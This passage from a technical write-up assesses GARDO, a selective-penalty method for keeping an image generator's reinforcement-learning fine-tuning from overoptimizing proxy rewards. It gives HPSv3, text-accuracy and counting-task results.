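| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on all images, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety factor | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same proxy score as unpenalized training with much less damage, but still did some. Its HPSv3 score was below the starting model's and well below the ordinary penalty's, though the ordinary penalty reached a lower proxy score. He and colleagues also report good results on Aesthetic and ImageReward as evidence of generalization, but HPSv3 is the better test because the other two models were used to choose which images to penalize. Some of the gain in variety is also to be expected, since the training signal and the measure both use cosine distances between image embeddings.

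When the proxy reward was the accuracy of text in the images, GARDO's HPSv3 score was 9.75 after 600 steps, slightly above the starting model's 9.70. By step 1,400, text accuracy had risen from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51. The selective penalty may therefore delay overoptimization more than prevent it.

The strongest evidence for penalizing fewer images comes from a counting task. The researchers trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the starting model got right 1 percent of the time. Accuracy was 9 percent with a penalty of 0.04 on all images, 28 percent with no penalty and 38 percent with GARDO.

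With a density reward, this gate, like an ensemble, would catch many outputs that exploit one encoder's errors but miss dull ones. A gated penalty would therefore restrain dull outputs less than an ordinary penalty would. The variety factor would partly make up for this, because if all the images in a group are identical, every distance is zero and none of them receives positive reinforcement.
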